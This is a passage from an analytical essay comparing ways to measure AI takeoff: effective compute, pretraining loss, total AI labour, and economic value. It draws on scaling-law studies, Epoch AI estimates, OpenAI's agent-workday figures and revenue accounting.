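All these estimates compare a result with the compute used in a training run, but that run accounts for less and less of a model's quality. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The apparent efficiency gain of more than 30× leaves out the teacher's own training compute. Distillation also doesn't advance the frontier, because someone has to train the larger model first. Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, can cause compute to be undercounted in the same way.

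Reinforcement learning takes place after the initial training on text, and companies publish little about how much compute it uses. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all its gains came from later training. A chart that counted only the initial training would have shown no growth in compute over that period. Adding the later compute would help, but it is harder to convert into 2020-FLOP. Ho suspects that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, which would mean the method has no single efficiency factor. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that reasoning training began to work partly because better data had made base models good enough to solve some of the practice problems.

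A reasoning model can also do better by thinking longer, and its accuracy on hard problems tends to rise by a similar amount each time its reasoning gets ten times longer. For example, a model might score 50% on a test with short reasoning, 60% with reasoning ten times as long, and 70% with reasoning a hundred times as long. If each 10-point gain would otherwise take ten times as much training compute, the same model has three different effective compute values, the highest 100 times the lowest.

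Evaluators can fix a budget for each task, but the choice of budget affects the result. If the budget is in dollars, an old model's score rises as chips get cheaper, without the model being retrained. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) shows that the choice of score also matters. It considers two models with equal effective training compute, one of which has a faster-growing budget for thinking. The model with the faster-growing budget eventually loses its lead in the share of problems solved, because that share cannot exceed 100%. It keeps its lead if the score counts nines of reliability, so that going from 99% to 99.9% is as big a step as going from 90% to 99%.

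Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the compute used for training models from the compute used for running experiments and for running AI researchers. He uses "effective compute" to mean the amount of research labour a fixed stock of chips can supply, which is closer to total AI labour than to Davidson's quantity. Two charts of "effective compute" may therefore show different things.

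### A measure of input

Effective compute has a true zero and no ceiling, so a chart of it can continue past any level of ability without anyone writing harder questions. But the efficiency factor comes from test results, so it becomes guesswork once the tests saturate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also notes that estimates of training compute for models since 2024 are uncertain. The axis has no mark for human level either. Davidson's 10^36 is a forecast of where it lies, and the curve could pass through the real point without changing slope.

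The most serious weakness of effective compute for judging takeoff is that it measures an input. Effective compute could grow 12× a year across a gap of 10,000× in two hypothetical worlds where AI can do 20% of all tasks at the start. In the first, AI can do another 20% after each tenfold increase. In the second, it stays at 20% until the last threefold increase and then learns to do everything. Effective compute grows identically in both worlds, so Davidson's takeoff time is 3.7 years in both, but people in the second would see almost the entire change in about five months.

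People who expect a sudden takeoff often compare it to human evolution. Astral Codex Ten presents this as MIRI's most widely debated argument, in which other apes could do little more than wave sharp sticks, and then a species appeared that could travel to the moon. Davidson used the same comparison with chimpanzees to argue that the gap might be small, but he still assumed that ability rises continuously as AI crosses it. Effective compute cannot test that assumption, because only a measure of what AI can do would reveal a jump.

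If a sudden discovery yields an algorithm that does the same work with a thousandth of the compute, effective compute rises a thousandfold, and the chart shows the jump once researchers have measured the gain. The conversion to 2020-FLOP fails only if the discovery makes possible something that 2020 algorithms could never have done with any amount of compute. The new system would then have no 2020-FLOP equivalent and could not be placed on the axis.

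## Using pretraining loss as the measure

Pretraining loss describes how well a model learned from what its developers put in, whereas effective compute describes the inputs themselves. During pretraining, a language model is trained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is -ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 10% gives 2.30 and 1% gives 4.61. Researchers average these losses over text that the model has not seen. They often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, so on average it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

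### The scaling law

Loss L falls as training compute C grows, and a simple formula fits the fall well:

L = E + A × C^(-a)

E is the floor, also called the irreducible loss. No predictor can get below it, because text is partly unpredictable. (Nobody can know for certain whether a stranger's email will begin with "Hi" or "Hello".) The rest is the reducible loss. If a is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(-0.05), or 0.89, which removes about 11% of it. Halving it takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. Here is an example with a floor of 1.7:

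| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.500 | 2.200 |
| 10× | 0.446 | 2.146 |
| 100× | 0.397 | 2.097 |
| 1,000× | 0.354 | 2.054 |
| 1,000,000× | 0.251 | 1.951 |

If compute grew tenfold every year, a chart of total loss would seem to show progress slowing down, even though the relation between loss and compute had not changed. The logarithm of the reducible loss, which is the loss above the floor, would fall in a straight line, but plotting it requires a value for the floor, which researchers can only estimate by fitting the formula. A fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 removes a third of the reducible loss if the floor is 1.7, but only a fifth if the floor is 1.5.

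Researchers like this axis because it is smooth and easy to measure. Every token of unseen text gives a graded result, so a few million tokens provide millions of measurements without anyone writing or marking a question. The law also predicts the loss of larger runs well. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used small runs to predict the loss of two runs that took about 300 times as much compute, and both predictions were within 0.7% of the actual loss.

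The smooth line describes only well-tuned training runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the scaling law in models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no law when they tried four combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to estimate it accurately. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. A single disappointing run may therefore reflect poor settings rather than a limit on what more compute can achieve.

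### Do abilities follow loss?

Loss is useful for judging takeoff only if it indicates what a model can do. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models shared one design and one tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. On 12 sets of questions, models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were large models early in training or small ones that had trained for longer.

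On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school maths problems in English and Chinese), models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold remained on the two exams under continuous scoring, so all-or-nothing marking cannot explain it there. A forecaster who had seen only models with loss above that level could have predicted the next model's loss perfectly and still failed to predict its new abilities.

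Gadre and colleagues found that average error on a group of 17 tasks fell predictably with loss. Their forecasts for a model with 6.9 billion parameters were within 3% of its actual average error for each of three training datasets. Forecasts for single tasks were much worse, and those for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were off by 26% to 82%. The researchers chose the 17 tasks from a list of 46 because small models already did clearly better than chance on them. They report that the result holds when harder tasks such as MMLU are added, but their models were still close to guessing on MMLU, so this did not test whether loss can predict an ability that appears late.

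*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the results for all 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, got worse, changed direction, varied erratically or showed no trend. This is compatible with the accurate forecasts of the average, because irregularities in individual tasks can cancel out. The 39% figure also depends on the experiment. For example, one common-sense test had an irregular trend in these data but a clean one in another study, which set up the questions differently.

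Schaeffer and colleagues examined how the scoring of multiple-choice tests weakens the link between models' results and their training compute. They used five model families and twelve benchmarks, and calculated the correlation for each question. On a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40% when they measured the probability relative to the listed wrong answers, and fell further when they marked each answer simply right or wrong.

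Most of these studies used small models straight after pretraining. Patel and colleagues point out that nobody had tested such forecasting methods on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Zhang and colleagues use pretraining compute instead of loss, and relate it to the best scores that models reach after further training. They estimate that a developer using 10^24 operations for pretraining can reach about 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard maths problems. Pretrained models were already close to the best attainable scores on knowledge tests, but far below them on maths and on following instructions. Before further training, models with more compute often scored lower than models with less, but the best scores after further training rose much more consistently with compute. Pretraining compute therefore seems to be a better predictor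 of what a model can do after further training than of what it can do immediately.

### The same loss on different text

Loss per token depends on how the tokeniser divides the text. Suppose one tokeniser splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200. A model with a loss of 2.0 per token using the first tokeniser and a model with a loss of 2.5 using the second have predicted the passage equally well, since both have a total loss of 500. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem.

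The choice of text used to measure loss is harder to correct for. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on ordinary web text, models with the same loss did equally well on HellaSwag, whichever collection they were trained on. When they used the same models and HellaSwag scores but measured loss on program code, the C4 models seemed to do much better at a given loss, probably because RedPajama contains more code and its models had learned to predict it.

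Training data also largely determines how loss on one text relates to loss on another. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that model size, tokeniser and even a switch from transformers to a very different design had little effect on that relationship. Lourie, Cho and colleagues conclude that models with the same perplexity have the same abilities if they were pretrained on the same data. The models on a chart of AI progress rarely meet that condition, because developers change their data from one generation to the next.

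Even among models trained on the same data, those with lower pretraining loss can perform worse after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero. In three of the five groups, some models with lower pretraining loss did worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. *Logic Before Language* (2026) studied models trained on symbolic exercises before ordinary text. Models given different kinds of exercise reached similar final perplexity, but their scores on tests of elementary skills still differed after 100 billion tokens of training.

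### Hard predictions are rare

Most tokens are easy to predict or depend on an author's habits. Suppose only one token in 10,000 depends on a hard step of reasoning, such as the answer at the end of a long calculation. If the probability a model gives those tokens rises from 1% to 90%, its loss on each falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045. In the example with a floor of 1.7, a developer could get the same fall from about 2% more compute. The same fall might also come from predicting commas slightly better. Near the floor, a tiny change in loss may therefore reflect a major new ability or no important change in ability.

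*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives some evidence that averaging loss across tokens discards useful information. Its method forecasts a model's accuracy from the model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the method's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard method. Some of this improvement may come from the earlier scores rather than the token losses.

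*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that the success of later training depends on how much probability a model gives to good answers. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a good solution to a problem, a hundred attempts will include at least one about 63% of the time, and further training can reward it. If the chance is one in a billion, there will almost certainly be nothing to reward. The two models can still have nearly the same average loss if such problems are rare in the text.

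### Ability gained after pretraining

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's work without improving its predictions of other people's text, and can even make those predictions worse. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback did very well on benchmarks and at writing long texts but had become worse at predicting the next token in arbitrary documents.

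An experiment in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) shows the same conflict in reverse. Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning lowered loss on unseen pretraining text, but in most comparisons it also lowered accuracy on reasoning problems. In those comparisons, judging the models by loss alone would have meant picking the weaker reasoner.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from later training, which is a serious problem for judging takeoff. According to SemiAnalysis, all of OpenAI's gains over one 18-month period came from later training, so a chart of pretraining loss would have shown no progress during that time.

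Pretraining loss can help predict how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles. But more reinforcement learning also raised the success rate of models that started from the same pretrained version. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led models to choose correct moves that they had almost never chosen before. Longer pretraining also led to better results after reinforcement learning in a language model trained on mathematical text. If this holds for frontier models, a forecast needs both the pretraining loss and the amount of later training.

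### People are poor at predicting tokens

Language models reach human level on this measure surprisingly easily. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports a game in which 60 people guessed the next token of a web page, saw the right answer and then guessed the one after it. They were right 29% of the time, against 56% for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, did no better than average. Part of the gap may come from the odd ways tokenisers split text, as it was considerably smaller when the researchers counted only whole words.

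Pretraining rewards a model for giving the correct token a high probability, not just for ranking it first, so the researchers also tried to estimate human perplexity. Nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so they showed 54 people two candidates at a time and asked how likely each was to be the right one. By this estimate, people did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. The estimate is rough, because people are bad at expressing uncertainty in numbers and could choose from only 11 levels of confidence.

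Language models predict the next token better than people do, but people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to allow for every continuation an author might have chosen. Knowing many facts, including obscure names, also helps with prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that this knowledge may account for the models' lead, and that a model can be superhuman at prediction and still plan badly.

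If takeoff began when AI matched people at predicting tokens, it began by 2019, when GPT-2 came out, years before AI could do a programmer's job. A model must reach a lower loss to do that job, but measuring how well people predict tokens does not show how much lower. The top end of takeoff does not correspond to a clear loss either, because loss cannot fall below the floor, but an AI could keep getting better at research after its predictions of human writing had almost stopped improving.

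Loss works best as a measure when a developer trains a series of models on the same data, tests them on the same unseen text and gives them the same later training. The developer can then use it to check whether a larger run went as planned and to forecast average scores on familiar kinds of task fairly well. It is a poor way to compare companies, follow progress across changes in training methods or date human-level AI. Outsiders may also lack the loss figures. Du and colleagues had to read the losses of Meta's first LLaMA models off the charts in Meta's paper, and the Llama 2 paper had no charts they could use.

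## Best-system quality versus total AI labour

A model's pretraining loss, benchmark scores, ECI score and time horizon all describe the quality of a single system, so they are the same whether its developer runs ten copies or ten million. Total AI labour is the work that all running copies can do together. It can grow enormously without any improvement in the best system, and it can fall temporarily when a company switches to a better one.

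The accounting takes two lines:

copies = compute available for running models ÷ compute needed per copy

total labour = copies × speed × quality weight

Compute here means operations per second, and speed is how fast one copy works compared with a person. The quality weight is the number of ordinary workers whose output one copy would match if it worked at human speed. It is the hardest term to estimate, because it varies by task and is zero for any task the model cannot do. METR's pilot comes close to comparing two such weights, since it found that people using Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6. But that speedup is for people working with a model, so it doesn't mean that one copy of Fable 5 could replace 1.8 copies of Opus 4.6.

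### How many workers can one company run?

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives an estimate for late 2025 in tokens per day, a measure that combines the number of model copies with their speed. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 needs between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from ChatGPT's message counts gave about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

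The number of workers that OpenAI's token output equals depends heavily on the conversion rate. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to 80 million workers. On METR's tasks, however, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, the output equals between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. A third method divides OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the human brain's, 10^15 operations per second, and gives only about 100,000 workers.

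This count of workers applies only to tasks that GPT-5 can do. Epoch AI points out that people can do many tasks that current models cannot, however much compute the models use. The count's growth is easier to trust than its level, because a wrong exchange rate cancels out if it stays the same from year to year. The rate may change, though, because newer models often reason at greater length and so use more tokens per task.

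### More labour from the same model

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, describes a dramatic jump in total AI labour. Karnofsky supposes that a company trains the first human-level AI around 2036 with 10^30 operations, and that each copy needs 10^14 operations per second to run. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to perhaps 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. If training took six months, the same chips could keep about 600 million copies running at once.

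Today's models give a much smaller number. At 300 billion operations per token, a training run of 10^26 operations uses as much compute as generating about 3×10^14 tokens. At the exchange rate from METR's tasks, those tokens equal between 170,000 and 1.7 million years of full-time work. Karnofsky's figure is hundreds of times higher because he assumes that training a model will take far more compute relative to running it.

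Switching hardware from training models to running them would also have added less at OpenAI than his example suggests. By Epoch AI's estimate, about 44% of the company's compute already went to running models, so using all of it that way would have multiplied the number of copies by only 2.3. A company could increase its *research* labour more by reassigning copies from customers to its own researchers. If those researchers had been using a tenth of the compute that runs its models and then took over the rest, their supply of AI labour would rise tenfold without new chips or a new model.

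Companies can quickly move compute between models. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, chip allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

Falling running costs increase the number of copies more steadily. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at about 3× a year for OpenAI and 4× for Anthropic. If the share of spending used to run models stays constant and prices track costs, OpenAI could buy about 39 times as much AI work of a fixed quality each year as the year before, and Anthropic about 52 times as much.

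A better model can have the opposite effect if it costs much more to run. The table shows a company that starts with 1,000 copies of a model and then makes one change at a time.

| Change | Copies | Speed | Quality weight | Total labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Company doubles its running compute | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Running cost falls to a tenth | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
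| Company switches to a model that is three times as good but costs 20 times as much to run | 50 | 1 | 3 | 150 |

In the last row, the best system has improved greatly, but total labour has fallen by 85%. A sensible company would give the new model only the work the old one could not do. If the new model's running cost then fell to a tenth, the company could run 500 copies and have 1,500 units of labour, more than it started with.

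A small gain in quality can also add a huge amount of labour. When a model first becomes good enough for some job, its quality weight for that job rises from zero. The company can then use its existing chips to run the model on that job within days, whereas a country short of engineers has to wait years for new ones.

### How a steady trend produces a sudden rise

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that AI research effort is growing 25× a year. This figure multiplies a 2.5-fold yearly increase in the compute available for running models by a tenfold yearly gain in running efficiency. The evidence for the efficiency gain includes the price of GPT-3.5-level performance on MMLU, which fell from $20 per million tokens to about $0.04 in under three years.

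The 25-fold figure assumes that developers use all their progress in training to run more copies of the same quality. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this underestimates the growth, because a given number of smarter AIs will often achieve more than twice as many ordinary ones would. Adding improvements made after pretraining, such as better use of tools, would raise the figure to 75-fold.

By one estimate, AI research effort grows by 2,400% a year and human research effort by 4%, so AI effort grows about 600 times as fast in percentage terms. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the AI line is about 80 times as steep. Whichever comparison is used, total labour changes little until AI's share is large. In this example, AI and human labour can replace each other, and they are nearly equal in year 2.

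| Year | Human labour | AI labour | Total | Growth in total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.16 | 100 | |
| 1 | 104 | 4 | 108 | 8% |
| 2 | 108 | 100 | 208 | 93% |
| 3 | 112 | 2,500 | 2,612 | 1,150% |

AI labour grows at the same rate throughout, so the sudden rise in the total does not require a breakthrough. A plot of the total alone would show almost no change until about a year before AI matched the entire human workforce. The growth rate after that point is a guess. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, where training runs cannot get any larger and AI does not speed up its own improvement, AI research effort still grows 5× a year for a decade.

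### Returns to parallel work

Ten times the labour seldom produces ten times the results. Workers duplicate one another's efforts, wait for one another and spend time coordinating. Davidson makes the same point in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, where he expects that doubling the talent in AI research would less than double the rate of progress. A simple way to model this is

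output = copies^p

where p is 1 if extra copies are as useful as the first ones, and lower if they get in one another's way.

| Copies multiplied by | Output, p = 1 | Output, p = 0.7 | Output, p = 0.5 | Output, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10× | 5× | 3.2× | 2× |
| 1,000 | 1,000× | 126× | 32× | 8× |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000× | 15,800× | 1,000× | 63× |

The effect of a single large jump in the number of AI workers depends heavily on p. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000. If all 7 million of its hypothetical digital workers could do AI research, they would outnumber those people 700 to one, but with p = 0.5 they would produce only about 26 times as much. These diminishing returns slow exponential growth but don't end it. If the number of copies multiplies by 25 every year and p is 0.5, output still multiplies by five each year.

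A faster copy avoids much of this loss. Ten copies cannot carry out ten steps at once if each step depends on the last, but one copy that works ten times as fast can finish them in a tenth of the time. The formula for total labour gives the same result for both cases, although with p = 0.5 the ten copies produce 3.2 times as much as one normal-speed copy and the fast copy produces ten times as much. Speed is therefore an important part of the forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

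Research has a second kind of diminishing return, because discoveries get harder as a field uses up its easy ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both kinds in their model and find that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of progress. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and limited equipment. Research effort rises ten-million-fold in their conservative scenario, so it would still meet the requirement if they had overestimated the growth in labour by a factor of a thousand.

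Extra labour might still achieve little if something else is in short supply. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of compute for experiments, not short of researchers. It quotes a Google Gemini researcher who thought the programme might go five times as fast with ten times the compute. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, even unlimited labour can at most double its pace. In an AI company, the AI copies supplying the labour also compete with experiments for chips.

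MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a vast supply of AI labour would design better experiments and get more out of existing data. That is plausible, but depends on the quality of the AI systems as well as their number. OpenAI's researchers still criticise the research judgment of the company's agents, according to The Rundown AI.

### Can many weaker workers replace a better one?

Running many copies of a model helps most when a task allows many attempts and each result can be checked easily. An automatic test can find the one working program among 300, but no such test exists for choosing the best of 300 research plans. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of including at least one success, but extra attempts don't help if the chance is zero. Attempts by copies of one model are also far from independent, as the repeated runs on METR's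 tasks showed. The copies tend to share the model's blind spots, unlike a group of people with different educations and habits.

Differences between people suggest how much quality might matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues, even though brain size and years of education vary only modestly. Several hundred ordinary researchers might produce as much work as one exceptional researcher, but they wouldn't necessarily have the same ideas.

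Karnofsky argues that the number of AI copies matters even if no copy is much more capable than a skilled person. He assumes the copies have abilities like those of scientists, software engineers and traders. Hundreds of millions of them could earn money, rent more chips and research ways to run still more copies on the same hardware. Ordinary organisations give this view some support, since a few thousand engineers can design an airliner that none of them could design alone.

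Dividing up the work succeeds only if some worker can do each part. Karnofsky's AI copies meet that condition because he assumes they can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. Current models do not, so a chart of their total labour is a poor guide to jobs that include even one essential step they cannot do. The two positions conflict mainly over AI that has already reached human level, and that conflict depends on how many problems need a mind better than any person's.

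### What OpenAI measured

The most direct public data on total AI labour come from inside OpenAI. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research organisation had used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, counting every eight hours of coding-agent running time as one agent-workday. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

An agent that runs for 24 hours counts as three workdays, so 3.1 equals roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. "Researcher" includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and the data cover most of the agents' use. Use varied widely among researchers. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June the heaviest 1% of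 users across the company regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day.

The November report gave a higher figure for October, an average running time of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI. More than two-thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Median use was worth $2,400 a day, about four times the August figure. This fits the trend Luke Emberson of Epoch AI describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen reports that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

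Running time less than doubled between the two reports while the dollar figure quadrupled. One reason may be that the first is an average and the second a median. Researchers may also have moved to models that cost more per hour, in which case part of the rise in dollars reflects quality rather than quantity. Willison (2026) guesses that a steep rise in spending in late July began when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model led people to run more copies, and model quality and the amount of AI labour rose together.

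Running time can overstate the work agents do. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the September figure in Fortune as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but an agent that spends six hours retrying a broken command adds as much running time as one that spends six hours on a useful experiment. Agents also fail often. Their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, to 46%, and their rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, though researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Running time can also understate the work done, because an agent may finish in 20 minutes what would take a person two hours.

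A survey in the November report allows a rough conversion from agent labour to human labour. The median respondent, out of 101, said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. If that means six people with agents are worth ten without, the agents add about two-thirds of a human workday for each remaining person. Dividing that by 5.7 agent-workdays gives about an hour of human work per agent-workday. The survey question was hypothetical, and the first few agent-hours are probably worth more than the last, but the estimate is far below one human workday per agent-workday.

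### Which questions depend on quality and which on quantity

The quality of the best system determines when AI first does something no person has managed, and when it can run a research project without human judgment at the difficult steps. Adding chips will not bring either date forward if the best model cannot do the work at all. Quality also matters most when only a few copies can run, for example if someone steals a model but has little hardware.

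The quantity of AI labour determines how many people's work AI could take over once it is good enough, and how quickly a company can clear a large backlog of tasks that a program can check. It also affects human oversight, since every additional agent produces work for somebody to review. A chip shortage limits quantity immediately without making existing models less capable.

How fast AI speeds up its own development depends on both the quality of the best system and the total amount of AI labour. Davidson thinks AI would probably take less than a year to go from matching human professionals at all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them, unless people chose to slow down. His main reason is the huge amount of AI labour that would be available for AI research. In his forecast, quality first has to reach human level, and the quantity of labour then determines how soon quality rises further.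 A chart of total labour alone wouldn't distinguish these stages, so someone testing the forecast needs to plot the best system's ability separately from the number and speed of the copies.

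## Measuring takeoff by economic value

AI labour is worth only what people get out of it, so an obvious alternative is to measure AI's progress in money. Money is a unit everyone understands, and prices help with the problem of combining different tasks, because buyers rather than test designers decide how much each task counts. If customers pay ten times as much for a contract review as for a product description, the review gets ten times the weight. But economic figures also depend on many things besides what AI can do.

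### Four economic quantities

Suppose a law firm pays $1,000 a year for an AI tool that saves it $10,000 of staff time. The developer's revenue from the firm is $1,000, but the firm's willingness to pay, the most it would spend rather than lose the tool, is about $10,000. If the lawyers use the saved hours to serve more clients, output per hour and total output both rise. If the firm dismisses staff who then find no other work, output per hour rises but total output doesn't. If a competitor offers an equally good tool for $100 and the developer has to match that price, revenue falls by 90%, although the tool saves as much time as before.

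Revenue is the easiest of these quantities to observe, and willingness to pay is the hardest. Someone who uses a free chatbot every day brings in no subscription revenue but might pay $50 a month to keep it. Measured output also largely excludes that benefit. Surveys like OpenAI's can ask people what they would give up to keep a service, but respondents don't have to pay the price they name.

### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

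In September 2026 several news outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) reports that the actual figure was $50 billion. The higher figure came from an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's accounting method. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

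Both methods comply with US accounting rules. But plotting September's figure next to October's would show a 29% fall in revenue, and a company in OpenAI's position could show 40% growth just by changing its method.

Annualising adds further uncertainty because one unusually busy month can be counted twelve times. A company typically takes its revenue for a quarter, a month or even a day and extends it to a full year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). According to Landymore (2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), OpenAI's version combines active subscriptions with a projection of customers' recent usage.

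Even when counted consistently, one company's revenue is not a good measure of AI's ability. OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, after growing 50% between the second and third quarters. Yet Hong notes that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the two models at the top of the ECI. Forlini links the stagnation partly to early users' dislike of the model and describes strong competition from Google and Anthropic. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic changes both companies' revenue without changing what AI can do. Using the whole industry's revenue avoids this problem, but only if every company counts partner sales in the same way.

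### How falling prices hide growing use

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so turning it into a measure of use requires a price index. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds several for text and code models, using about 21,000 posted prices. The simplest index tracks each model's price from month to month. It fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because developers rarely cut the price of an old model. They usually release a better one at a similar price.

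To capture that improvement, Zhu estimated each model's ability from benchmark scores and calculated how the price of a fixed level of ability changed. This quality-adjusted price index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Epoch AI estimates a much faster fall, 13-fold a year, partly because it tracks the cheapest model at a given level of performance rather than the whole market.

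If an AI company's revenue stayed flat for a year, the amount of AI it sold would have grown by about 7% using the first index, 67% using the quality-adjusted index and 1,200% using Epoch AI's rate. These figures assume the company's prices moved with the index. Zhu cannot check this because the data contain list prices, not the discounts large customers negotiate. The data are also insufficient to establish whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell.

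Pricing in dollars still requires an ability scale with equal intervals. Zhu flagged six benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but it changed the gaps between them. In the version of the analysis that took the ability estimates at face value, the yearly fall in price shrank from 59% to 32%.

The index also fell unevenly, so looking at a short period can mislead. In the main version, half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall at all from January to July 2026. A reader could conclude that prices had collapsed from a chart of either of those two months, or that progress had stopped from a chart of early 2026.

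Total output can also understate growth in use. Statisticians weight products by what people spend on them, so if AI made legal advice almost free, a huge increase in the advice people received might add little to measured growth.

### The last 10% of a job

Suppose an accountant needs ten hours to produce a report, and AI takes over tasks that fill nine of those hours. Even if the AI does them instantly and at no cost, she still has to do the last hour herself, so she can finish at most ten reports in the time one used to take. In general, if AI takes over a share s of the working time, output per worker can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1-s).

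| Share of working time AI takes over | Maximum output per worker |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2× |
| 80% | 5× |
| 90% | 10× |
| 99% | 100× |
| 100% | No limit from human time |

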